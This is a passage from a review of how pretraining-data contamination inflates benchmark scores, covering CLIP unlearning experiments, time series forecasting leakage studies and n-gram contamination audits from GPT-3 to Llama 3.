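Developers of newer encoders have also concentrated on individual images. For DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder released in 2023, Meta removed near-duplicates of the test images in the benchmarks it used. But it built most of the corpus by searching a large pool of web images for pictures similar to those in existing datasets, including ImageNet and standard collections of birds, cars, aircraft and flowers. Pictures of the benchmark classes are therefore more common in the corpus than in a random sample of the web. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3 (2025), was trained partly on ImageNet itself. Neither model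 can support a claim about new classes on miniImageNet, because all of miniImageNet's classes come from ImageNet.

### Removing the classes from CLIP

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot retrain CLIP without a given set of classes, because its training data is not public and the computation would be too expensive for most of them. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, instead tried to remove the classes from the trained model. They call the standard tests "partially transductive" because CLIP has very probably trained on the classes it is supposed to learn from a few examples.

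In their tests, the ordinary CLIP averaged 62.3% with no labelled examples across seven datasets, including dog breeds, car models and flowers. CoOp, a popular method that uses labelled examples to tune the prompt, reached 64.0% with one picture per class and 78.5% with sixteen. Since CLIP scored almost as high with no examples as CoOp did with one, the one-shot score is not evidence that one example is enough to learn a class.

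To make CLIP unlearn a dataset, Kravets and colleagues estimated how much each weight matters for that dataset and how much it matters for several others that CLIP should retain. They used the Fisher information, which is based on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. If $F_f$ is a weight's importance for the data to be forgotten and $F_r$ its importance for the data to be retained, the weight shrinks whenever $F_f > \alpha F_r$, by the factor

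$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_r}{F_f},\ 1\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how selective the procedure is and $\lambda$ how strong. On five other datasets, which they had used for neither purpose, accuracy fell by about 3 points or less.

Kravets and colleagues then ran 13 existing few-shot methods on the altered model, with 1 to 16 labelled pictures per class. The average accuracy of one of them, CoOp, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. They report an average drop of 55% for the 13 methods. That figure is in percentage points, and it matches their tables only if their own method is included as a fourteenth. The 13 existing methods fell from 70.6% to 12.7% on average, or 58 points.

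Whether these numbers show what CLIP would score on classes it had never seen depends on whether the unlearning removed its knowledge of the classes or only suppressed it. Zero-shot accuracy doesn't settle this. After unlearning, it averages 3.5%, about four times chance. The table mostly gives percentages but lists zero-shot results for the altered models as fractions, so this average appears as 0.035. Misread as a percentage, that would be far below chance and would suggest active suppression.

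For a better check, Kravets and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP on ImageNet, with captions made from the class names. They left the dogs, the birds or the vehicles out of the training data for some versions. They trained another version on everything, then made copies of it unlearn one of those groups. If unlearning a group is a good substitute for never training on it, few-shot methods should do equally well on both kinds of model. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the omitted or unlearned classes.

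| Few-shot method | Classes absent from training | Classes unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| 13 existing methods, 1 to 16 labelled pictures | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| SEPRES, the new method, 1 to 16 labelled pictures | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| SEPRES, 16 labelled pictures | 24.0 | 41.8 |

Existing methods perform about as well on a model that has unlearned a group of classes as on one trained without that group, and Kravets and colleagues conclude that the two procedures have a similar effect. The results for their own method, SEPRES, count against this conclusion. With 16 labelled pictures of each kind of bird, it reached 56.4% accuracy on the model that had unlearned birds, but only 28.6% on the one that had never trained on them. The models trained without a group were also 3 to 7 points less accurate on other classes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The unlearned model had probably kept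 much of what it had learned about birds, which SEPRES was able to use.

The results for the full-sized CLIP suggest that its image network could still tell the objects apart after unlearning, which had mainly damaged the connection between the pictures and their names. SEPRES is an existing method, SEP, with a freely trainable correction added to the text network's output for each class name. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, with 16 labelled pictures per class, SEP scored 18.2% after unlearning and SEPRES scored 94.8%, compared with 96.5% for SEPRES on the original model. This result alone doesn't prove that CLIP remembered the classes, because general-purpose image features might separate a pizza from a motorbike even if the model had never trained on either. It does show that higher accuracy than the 13 low scores is possible on an unfamiliar class.

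The 58 points are therefore a poor estimate of inflation, but they do show that most of these methods depend on CLIP having already learned what the class names refer to. The standard tests don't reveal this limitation, which matters to a user classifying images of a newly identified disease whose name the text network has not learned.

### When the classes are new but the domain is familiar

Even a benchmark with separate training and test classes may help the model a good deal. Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, uses different characters for training and testing, but all of them are black strokes on a white background. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured how much this visual similarity helps, using three standard few-shot methods on eight datasets, including handwritten characters, music notation, medical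 scans and ordinary photographs. Test classes were always absent from the pretraining data.

Pretraining on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over a model trained only on the few labelled pictures in each test episode. Pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the 9.66-point difference an optimistic bias.

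The results behind this average vary widely. In-domain pretraining added roughly 37 to 46 points on the characters and the music notation, well ahead of out-of-domain pretraining. On the two photographic benchmarks, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, the in-domain advantage was only 2 to 3 points.

These figures were also measured before the models had adapted to the task. Fine-tuning each model on the labelled pictures in the episode added 7.69 points for models with out-of-domain pretraining and 1.37 for those with in-domain pretraining. If those averages cover the same runs, fine-tuning closes about six points of the ten-point gap. A user who can fine-tune would then lose much less from an unfamiliar domain than the headline figure suggests.

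The advantage depends on more than domain. In 20-way tests on Omniglot with five labelled examples per character, in-domain pretraining gave 61.7% accuracy. Pretraining on the seven other datasets gave 53.8% on average, but the best of them gave 72.6%. Omniglot has only 20 images of each character, so a larger dataset from another domain may have been more useful. The out-of-domain average also includes some datasets that would be poor choices for handwriting, such as medical scans.

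The experiments without labels are the most relevant to self-supervised pretraining. In the more successful version, each unlabelled picture was its own class, with several distorted copies as the labelled examples, and the model had to match the original to its copies. After fine-tuning on the episode, the average gain was 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for pretraining with real labels. As in Hu and colleagues' results, nearly all the benefit came from the pictures rather than the labels. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tried this only out of domain, so they did not measure what unlabelled pictures from the same domain would add. Their networks were also small and their images only 40 pixels wide, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to an encoder such as DINOv2.

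The in-domain score is biased only for some users. It is a fair forecast for someone who wants to identify another bird species and has thousands of labelled photographs of other birds. It is too high for someone deciphering a rare script if they have no other characters from the same source. A hospital often has plenty of scans and few labels, much like the users RAFT had in mind, so it can pretrain on its own unlabelled scans.

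Whether class overlap matters depends on how the classifier will be used. Hu and colleagues are right that overlap doesn't undermine estimates of accuracy on new images of familiar things, and most people who classify images are working with familiar things. Kravets and colleagues are concerned with users who must recognise something new, such as an emerging disease or a new type of AI-generated harmful content. A score of 93% on miniImageNet after pretraining on all of ImageNet is a poor guide to the accuracy those users can expect. The scores of 68% to 72% from networks pretrained only on the base classes are a better guide, but they may be too low because those networks had far less training data than a real user would have.

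## Forecasting models trained and tested on the same archives

A forecasting test gives the model part of a series, such as a year and a half of daily rainfall at one gauge, and compares its forecast with what the gauge recorded next. Those later readings are the answers, and they are in the same file as the earlier ones. If the pretraining corpus contains the whole series, self-supervised pretraining trains the model directly on the answers, because its targets are the next values in the series. Input-only contamination, which had little effect in Dubey's text experiments, can occur here only if the corpus's copy of the series ends before the test period.

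The models here are time series foundation models, which developers pretrain once on a large collection of series and then apply to other series without further training. Most of their published scores are zero-shot, meaning that the model gets the recent history of the series it is forecasting but no solved examples from other series. The sizes of the effects below therefore don't carry over to few-shot accuracy, but the same method can be used to put an upper limit on how much contamination could have inflated a released model's scores, without training an uncontaminated copy.

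### Direct and indirect leakage

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a training corpus can leak information about a test series. In direct leakage, the corpus contains the test series itself. In indirect leakage, it contains a correlated series that covers the test period. For example, a model trained on Germany's DAX share index through the crash of early 2020 has learned something about the American S&P 500 in the same weeks, even if the S&P 500 was not in its training data.

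Of 401 datasets traced through the papers on 22 models, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. This makes it hard to compare all 22 models at once, though a dataset that only one model trained on is still new to the other 21. But dataset names are a poor guide to what a model has seen. For example, Elecdemand is part of Australian Electricity Demand with the values divided by 1,000.

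A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), distinguishes leakage through a model's weights from leakage through its inputs, such as when a tester supplies a revised figure that nobody had on the forecast date. Cleaning the pretraining corpus does not prevent the second kind.

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) forecast ridership on the Madrid metro using models trained only on data from the city's other forms of transport. The mean error was 248 when the training data covered the test period and 439 when it ended before that period. Almost every training series was closely related to metro ridership, which is unlikely in a large corpus.

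Meyer and colleagues trained small models on 484 series, only seven of them share indices, and had them forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Up to 1 May, the models whose index data ran to the end of 2020 had about 12% less error than those whose index data stopped in December 2019, and they did better in eight of ten runs. After that date they had no advantage. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which covers many of the same companies, so this is close to direct leakage. The index data that stopped in 2019 also began only in 2015 and included no crash as large as the one in 2020. Training another set of models on the 2008 crash would show how much of the 12% came from having seen any crash at all.

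### Where the large figures come from

Meyer and colleagues also re-examined a published benchmark in which three models were unknowingly tested on datasets from their own pretraining. They report that mean squared error on those datasets was "47% - 184% lower" than for the best models without the leak. An error cannot be more than 100% lower, so they probably divided the difference by the leaking model's error, though they give no formula. If so, the clean models' errors were 47% to 184% higher, and the leaking models' errors were 32% to 65% lower.

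That is still large, and on datasets without leakage the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. But the comparison uses different models, so part of the lead may reflect how well each model suits each dataset.

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison for *GIFT-Eval*, a forecasting benchmark. They retrained Moirai, a foundation model whose original corpus overlapped with the benchmark, on a corpus without the benchmark's datasets. On Seattle traffic readings taken every five minutes, leakage made a large difference to the errors of the two larger versions of Moirai. The table gives errors at the medium forecast length, as a fraction of the error from repeating the previous season's values.

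| Moirai version | Original, with leakage | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Base | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Large | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Elsewhere the results were mixed. The two versions were about equal on restaurant visits and product sales, and the leaking version was worse at every size on one set of daily traffic data. Meyer and colleagues report an average advantage for the leaking version of 8 points for short forecasts, 15 for medium and 29 for long. Their short-forecast average leaves out five datasets that GIFT-Eval tests only at that length, and including them cuts the advantage to about 3 points. A third of the long-forecast figure comes from one pair of scores, in which the retrained large model did far worse (1.69) than the retrained base model (0.61). That looks more like a failure of one retrained model than a benefit of leakage. Some of the Seattle figures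 also repeat those of another dataset, probably because of a copying error.

The Seattle five-minute result is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that Moirai recalled the answers. The benchmark tests on only the last 10% of each series, while the retraining removed whole datasets, so the retrained model also lost the earlier history of the same sensors. A traffic department could legitimately train on that history before forecasting next week's traffic.

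### Rain gauges inside and outside the corpus

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied Chronos, a released model whose training files include daily rainfall from one group of American weather stations but not from other gauges in the same national archive. They took about 300 windows from each group, all from 2010 to 2014, with 512 days for the model to read and 64 to forecast. When they checked the 300 in-corpus windows against the training files day by day, every value matched in 299. They dropped the other window, which had a day missing.

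The gauges outside the corpus were typically 39 km from the nearest gauge in it, so they recorded many of the same storms. Indirect leakage therefore affects both groups, and comparing them measures only the added effect of having a gauge's own record in the corpus.

Chronos converts amounts of rain into tokens and predicts them as a language model would, so the researchers scored it by its training loss, token cross-entropy, summed over the forecast. Lower scores are better. The version with 46 million parameters averaged 139.7 on windows from gauges in its training data and 134.7 on windows from other gauges. All four versions did worse on the gauges they had trained on.

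This could still hide a benefit from leakage if those gauges had less predictable rain. The researchers therefore measured each window's difficulty without using any model:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean daily rain over the 64 forecast days}}{\text{mean day-to-day change over the 512 earlier days}}$$

They then fitted

$$\text{CE} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in corpus}] + \gamma d + \varepsilon$$

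where $\beta$ is the difference between the groups at equal difficulty. A benefit from leakage would make it negative. The estimate was +3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The end of the interval most favourable to leakage, −6.46, is 4.8% of the outside gauges' average, and this is the upper limit on the advantage. A benefit of that size would mean that the model gave the observed values about 10% more probability on average (a geometric mean over the forecast), though not on every day.

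The limit was 4.8% to 5.2% across the four versions, or 5.2% to 5.7% when the calculation allowed for nearby gauges sharing weather. Three other definitions of difficulty gave lower limits. All these limits assume that the adjustment removes the whole difference in difficulty. Training on a gauge should not make its rain harder to forecast, so the remaining +3.15 is either chance or difficulty that the adjustment missed. If it is all missed difficulty, the limit for the 46-million-parameter version rises to about 7%.

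As a check that doesn't depend on $d$, the researchers ran five control models from three other families (Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama), whose published corpora do not list these gauges. All five also did worse on the in-corpus gauges than on the others. If Chronos had benefited from training on them, this gap should have been smaller for Chronos than for the controls. On a common scale, it was smaller by the equivalent of 1.2% of cross-entropy, which could be due to chance, with an upper limit of 5.8%. The check assumes that difficult rainfall affects all the models alike, but TimesFM's loss followed $d$ much more closely than the others' did.

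### Planted copies and the dose in pretraining

To find out how much exposure would matter, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati continued training six models on a small corpus of rainfall windows. They planted some windows up to 32 times, so over ten passes a model saw each planted window between 10 and 320 times. Some planted windows appeared as exact copies, some only as near-duplicates (correlation 0.99), and some only in blends with another series. The table shows the lowest number of exposures at which the model improved detectably more on the planted windows than on windows it never saw.

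| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million and 709 million parameters | 20 | Never | Never |
| TimesFM, 200 million and 500 million parameters | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | Never | Never | Never |

The researchers repeated the run for two of the models and scored them after every pass. Exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and 9 in the smaller TimesFM. Excluding Moirai, the range for exact copies is therefore 8 to 80 exposures.

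Chronos had far less exposure to these records in its actual pretraining. It trained mostly on 10 million prepared segments, each taken from one series or blended from two or three. By the researchers' estimate, about 119,000 of these were unmixed records from the in-corpus stations, covering rainfall and four other variables, and training drew each one about 4.6 times. That makes about 550,000 extracts of at most 576 days each, from records totaling 235 million daily values. If training treated the five variables alike, each day of a rainfall record appeared in about 1.2 unmixed extracts and about six blends. The chance that training presented a particular test window whole was about 1 in 550.

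The planted doses are not directly comparable with this, because the planting experiment counts whole windows. The experiment also made memorisation easy, because planted windows made up 19% of the corpus and no training data followed them to make the model forget. Even so, neither of the two models checked after a single exposure showed a detectable effect, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed with only ten windows per dose.

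### Why a limit says more than a failed detection

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati also tried to detect the contamination in the released Chronos, using four scores based on the model's loss. Given one window from each group, the scores identified the in-corpus window 48% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is consistent with no inflation, but a score can also miss inflation that exists. In the planting experiment, 20 exposures to exact copies lowered the cross-entropy by 17% more than training did for unseen windows, though two of the ten windows accounted for most of that. Three of the four scores still performed close to chance.

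*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a contamination detector designed for forecasting models. It briefly fine-tunes the model on a dataset and checks for unusually quick improvement, because a low loss alone may only mean that the series is smooth and seasonal. With contaminated and clean datasets weighted equally, its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also classified 97% of datasets collected after the models' release as clean, but a detector that classified every dataset as clean would score 100% on that test.

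An upper limit on the effect of contamination is more informative than a failure to detect it, because the limit shows how large the effect could still be. A study with few windows can easily miss contamination, and a careless reader may take that result as evidence that there is none. The same study would have a wide interval and so, usually, a high upper limit. The rain gauge study was not very sensitive either. It would reliably have detected only a gap of 11.5% or more, and its upper limit is lower than that because the observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would produce.

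### Why later data misled

Meyer and colleagues want every test period to begin after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This prevents both kinds of leakage and makes the ranking of models fair. The difference between a model's scores on old and new data measures inflation only if the two sets are equally hard.

The earlier rainfall was harder for the model to forecast than the later rainfall. At gauges whose records were not in the corpus for either period, the cross-entropy of the 46-million-parameter Chronos was 134.7 for 2010 to 2014 and 124.4 for windows from June 2024 onwards, a difference that direct leakage cannot explain. A researcher who compared the in-corpus windows with the later ones would have found the model doing 12% worse on data it had trained on, a large enough gap to hide any plausible benefit from leakage. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati had seen a sign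 of this difference before they ran any model, when they could tell the two periods apart about 60% of the time using a simple statistic of the raw rainfall.

Testing on later data does not always mislead. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) splits its test data at June 2024, and the performance of two forecasting models that had trained on neither part differed by less than 2% between the two periods. The comparison is usable because it includes models known to be uncontaminated in both.

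### Reconciling the large and small effects

Differences in how often the models were trained on the same data, and in model size, explain part of the disagreement. Chronos was trained on each day of rain about once, while Moirai and TimesFM made more than one pass through their corpora on average. Moirai gained a lot in GIFT-Eval but memorised nothing in the planting experiment, which used the small version because the large one could not be trained stably. The small version gained little in GIFT-Eval too.

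The studies also measured different things. Chronos predicted each day's rain from the true values for all previous days, so its cross-entropy reflects forecasts one day ahead. GIFT-Eval found that leakage helped least in short forecasts and most in long ones, where recent values help less and memory could help more. A 5% limit on cross-entropy therefore does not apply to the error of a two-month forecast. The usual error measure would not have helped, because about 73% of days were dry and Chronos scored exactly the same as a constant forecast of no rain.

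Study design probably matters most. The large figures come from comparisons in which the models also differed, or everything they had learned about a set of sensors did. The rain gauge study compares gauges that shared a climate and many of the same storms. Its limit covers only the benefit of having seen a gauge's own record, not the effect of indirect leakage, which both groups had. Dubey's experiment and the protein studies differ in a similar way, and there unfamiliarity with a whole family seemed to reduce performance more than unfamiliarity with particular items.

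The method also needs a corpus that outsiders can check value by value and a comparable set of data that the developers happened to leave out. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati looked for this combination in data on electricity use, global weather reconstructions and rainfall, and found it only in the rainfall data.

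## Searching the corpus for test items and rescoring the rest

A developer who has the pretraining corpus can search it for the test items, remove any it contains, and score the model on the rest. Language-model developers have done this since GPT-2, and OpenAI did the same with images when it checked CLIP. The audit needs no second model, so it takes far less compute than the paired training runs described earlier. But as with any comparison of items within one model, a difference in difficulty between the removed items and the rest can look like inflated accuracy.

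### How an audit works

The auditor first normalises the test and the corpus so that trivial differences don't hide a match. For GPT-3, this meant lowercasing the text and deleting punctuation. The procedure in *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, also deletes common English words and standard exam instructions.

Most audits match test items to the corpus by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The same n can cover very different amounts of text. Thirteen words span a longer passage if common words were deleted first, and thirteen tokens usually span a shorter passage than thirteen words.

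The auditor must also decide how much of an item has to match. Some rules flag an item for a single shared n-gram, and others require a minimum percentage of the item to match. Jiang and colleagues applied a rule of the second kind to training documents, using six-token matches. In one case, the flagged share fell from 76% to 43% when they raised the required overlap from 70% to 80%.

Finally, the auditor scores the model on the whole test and on the clean subset, the items without a sufficient match. The estimate of inflation is

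$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the audit flags 300. The model gets 80% of the flagged items right and 60% of the clean ones, or 66% overall, so the estimated inflation is 66 − 60 = 6 points. If the flagged items are easier than the clean ones, and the model would have got 75% of them right without seeing them in pretraining, the true inflation is 0.3 × (80 − 75) = 1.5 points. If they are harder, and it would have got only 50% right, the true inflation is 0.3 × (80 − 50) = 9 points.

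In general, the audit overstates inflation by

$$f\,(u - A_{\text{clean}})$$

where $f$ is the flagged share and $u$ is the accuracy the model would have had on the flagged items unaided. A negative result means that the audit understates inflation, and it can even miss it entirely. If exposure raised accuracy on the 300 items from 40% to 60%, the flagged and clean items would have the same score and the audit would report zero, although inflation would be 6 points.

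If wrongly flagged items are as difficult as the rest, removing them only makes the clean subset smaller and its score noisier. But when the search misses a test item's copy in the corpus, the item stays in the clean subset and raises its score, so contamination appears to inflate accuracy less than it does.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2's developers searched its training data for 8-word matches with test items. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, removing every item with a match lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. They concluded that overlap gave a small but consistent benefit.

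The GPT-3 audit is the most fully documented of the early ones, and it tested few-shot scores. Before training, Brown and colleagues tried to remove the test items. Where a document shared 13 words in a row with a test item, their program cut those words and a window of 200 characters around them. It discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and discarded the whole document if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. It ignored any run of 13 words that matched more than ten documents, since most such runs were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases.

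A bug made the filter for removing test items from the training data fail on long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues discovered this through their later overlap analysis, when retraining the model would have cost too much, so they rescored it on clean subsets of the tests. They flagged any item that shared at least one sequence of n words with the training data. They set n for each test based on the length of its shorter items, between 8 and 13 for ordinary tests and 2 for most word puzzles.

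This strict rule flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed. The table shows some of the tests that needed a closer look. QuAC and DROP are reading comprehension tests scored by F1, and the other scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on clean items | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | Reported with an asterisk |
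| Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 | Reported with an asterisk |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 | Reported, with the overlap noted |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | Reported |
| QuAC | over 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | Reported |
| Anagrams (one of two versions) | 7% | 40.2 | 37.4 | Reported |

The drop on PIQA may reflect a difference in difficulty rather than memorisation. The corpus contained some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used as sources, and items copied from those pages may be easier. Brown and colleagues suspected this because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They could not prove it, so they added the asterisk.

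"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that 132 of the Winograd test's puzzles were in the training data, in a different format from the one used for testing. The main text gives the share of puzzles flagged as possible overlaps as 45%, but the counts in the appendix (164 of 273) give 60%.

On DROP and QuAC, every match inspected was a source passage without the test's questions or answers. The clean subsets were also tiny, with only 38 of QuAC's 7,353 items clean, so the 10-point rise there means little. On the anagram task, the flagged items were mostly palindromes and trivial puzzles such as "kayak = kayak", and removing them made the test harder.

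Brown and colleagues dropped four Wikipedia-based language-modelling tests and the Children's Book Test because the corpus contained almost all of their text, which left no usable clean subset.

They concluded that either their rule had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. They recognised that the clean items might be easier, which could hide real inflation in the scores, but they thought this unlikely because so many differences were close to zero and the small models showed the same pattern. This is a reasonable argument against large, widespread inflation, but it does not rule out inflation on individual tests.

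### PaLM and GPT-4

Google flagged a test item for PaLM (2022) only if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, as Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023). A single match can be misleading for a test such as BoolQ, because its passages come directly from the web but its questions do not. Across ten tests, the largest PaLM model's score on all items ranged from 5.8 points below its score on the unflagged items to 3.5 points above it, so there was no consistent sign that contamination inflated the scores.

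For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI deleted spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each test item, and flagged the item if any of the strings occurred in a training document. It then rescored the model without the flagged items.

Sampling reduces the compute needed for the search but makes it unreliable for partial copies. Three independent draws find no match about 12% of the time when half of an item's possible strings occur in the corpus, and 73% of the time when a tenth do. A changed character can also hide a copy, although the search would still usually catch a copy of the whole item with one small edit.

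### The four-subset test

In the Llama 2 audit, Meta's researchers measured the share of each test item's tokens that lay inside a match of more than 10 tokens with the pretraining data. They allowed up to four mismatched tokens per match so that small formatting differences would not hide a copy. They then divided each test once into "clean" items, with less than 20% of their tokens matched, and "not clean" items, and again into "dirty" items, with at least 80% matched, and "not dirty" items.

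For each of these four overlapping subsets, they calculated

$$Z_k = \frac{\bar{X} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $k$ is the number of items in the subset, $\bar{X}$ is the model's average score on them, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the average for $k$ items drawn at random from the whole test. They counted a test as affected only if $|Z_k|$ was above 2 for all four subsets, with the clean items scoring below average and the dirty ones above it.

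Only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU met this standard for both model sizes listed, 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. MMLU as a whole met it only for the larger model. That model scored 82.5% on HellaSwag overall, 80.0% on the clean items and 92.2% on the dirty ones.

The four conditions are not fully independent. The clean and not-clean subsets together make up the whole test set, so if one scores below average, the other must score above it. The larger subset in each pair always has the smaller $|Z_k|$ and usually determines the outcome. Suppose a model gets 80% right on 50 dirty items and 60% on 950 clean ones. $Z_k$ is about 2.8 for the dirty items but only −0.6 for the clean ones, so the statistical test finds no effect. It can therefore miss a large effect on a few items, although here that effect inflates the overall score by only about a point.

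A significant result also doesn't show why the subsets differ. In the example with 300 flagged items, $Z_k$ is about −3.4 for the clean items and 5.1 for the flagged ones. If both groups also met the 20% and 80% cut-offs, the test would show an effect whether the true inflation was 1.5 points or 9.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, used the same test on two small models that they had trained from scratch on instructions paired with responses. They searched for matches of 13 and 20 tokens on eight benchmarks. The 600-million-parameter model showed no significant effect. The 1-billion-parameter model showed one only on DROP, and only with n = 13:

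| Subset | Average share of tokens matched | Items | Score | $Z_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| Not clean | 90.5% | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Not dirty | 6.1% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| Dirty | 97.5% | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

The average for the whole test was 82.3, so the audit suggests about 1.2 points of inflation. At n = 20, the result was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues give no figures for that setting, but the clean subset's −2.53 was already close to the cut-off of −2, so moving a modest number of items between subsets could have made it non-significant. Requiring a longer match may have removed false alarms or missed altered copies. It would help to know whether the matched documents contained DROP's questions and answers or only its passages, which is what Brown and colleagues found for GPT-3.

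Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure to test examples is unlikely to explain their models' scores. Their conclusion is fair for copied items. But most of their training data came from FLAN and Tasksource, large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, and the audit can't measure how much of a score comes from training on those tasks.

### Choosing the rule that predicts the largest gain

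In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Aaditya Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues compared four rules for flagging contaminated test items. They applied the rules to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the first Llama family and three from the Pythia family. They judged each rule by whether the items it flagged had raised the score, measured as the difference between the full score and the clean score.

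Three of the rules came from the audits of GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. The fourth, their own, counts only the longest single match in each item, so that short matches from unrelated documents can't add up to a high score for an item that never appeared whole. With this rule, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant difference, compared with 33 to 37 for the others. Only this rule produced any significant differences on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. No rule was best everywhere, and the longest-match rule did worse than the others on HellaSwag at most thresholds.

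Shorter matches were more informative. Under PaLM's rule, 34% of PIQA items had some overlap with n = 10 and 68% with n = 8, and the additional items increased the estimated gain. Counting only strings that occurred several times in the corpus excluded items that seemed to matter. Allowing mismatched tokens made almost no difference.

The estimated gains were much larger than those in most developers' audits. The 65-billion-parameter Llama gained an estimated 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues conclude that earlier audits underestimated contamination because their rules missed too many contaminated items.

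This conclusion assumes that contamination causes the difference in scores, though they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Choosing the rule and threshold with the strongest result also favours rules that happen to separate easy items from hard ones. They consider such a rule unlikely to work across many benchmarks, but it would if widely copied items were generally easier.

Their threshold plots suggest that flagged and clean items may differ in difficulty. On some tests, flagging items with weak matches lowered the estimated gain, which they interpret as a sign of false alarms. But false alarms of average difficulty would leave the clean score unchanged on average. The gain can fall only if the clean score rises, so the model must have done worse on the newly flagged items than on the remaining clean ones. Long mathematics problems, for instance, contain more phrases that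 could match by chance and may also be harder.

An example from Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues shows how hard it is to recognise a useful match. A GSM8K problem involves assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest text in the corpus mentions "84 cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not, which they take as a sign that the match was probably real contamination. A simpler explanation is that larger models are better at arithmetic problems, since the answer to a problem with 84 cars would not answer this one.

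Trying many thresholds also raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent thresholds and no real effect, at least one would pass a 5% significance test 40% of the time. Real thresholds flag overlapping sets of items, so the risk is smaller, but still above 5%.

Meta largely adopted this approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It used 8-token matches and, for each benchmark, chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain across the three model sizes. The table shows the results for some of the benchmarks.

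| Benchmark | Items flagged | Estimated gain, 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Matching 8-token sequences flagged too much of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval and MBPP to give a useful estimate for any of them. These are some of the tests that developers cite most often.

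The 41-point gap on BIG-Bench Hard is weak evidence of inflation, because only 5% of the benchmark's items were clean and it combines many different tasks. If most of the clean items came from a few hard tasks, the gap could be very large without any contamination.

The near-identical gains on PIQA across model sizes are also ambiguous. Brown and colleagues took a similar pattern as a sign that the flagged items were easier, because small models memorise less. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues point out that large models already do well on the clean items of tests like this one, which leaves less for contamination to add. This could offset the large models' greater memorisation, so contamination could also produce similar gains across sizes.

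HellaSwag illustrates how much the estimates depend on the rule and the corpus:

| Model | Rule | Items flagged | Full score minus clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Any match of 13 words | 2% | 0.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | At least 20% of tokens inside matches of 40 tokens or more | 26% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8-token matches, with the threshold chosen for the largest gain | 85% | 14.3 |

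Llama 2's rule required longer matches than GPT-3's but flagged more items, so Llama 2's corpus probably contained more of HellaSwag's text. The increase from 2.5 to 14.3 points may be due more to the new rule than to the corpus. When Godey and colleagues used other models to account for item difficulty, they estimated that OLMo-2-1B's HellaSwag score was inflated by less than one point. They studied a different model and corpus, but their much smaller estimate is a reason to treat the 14.3 points with caution.

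### Harmless matches and missed copies

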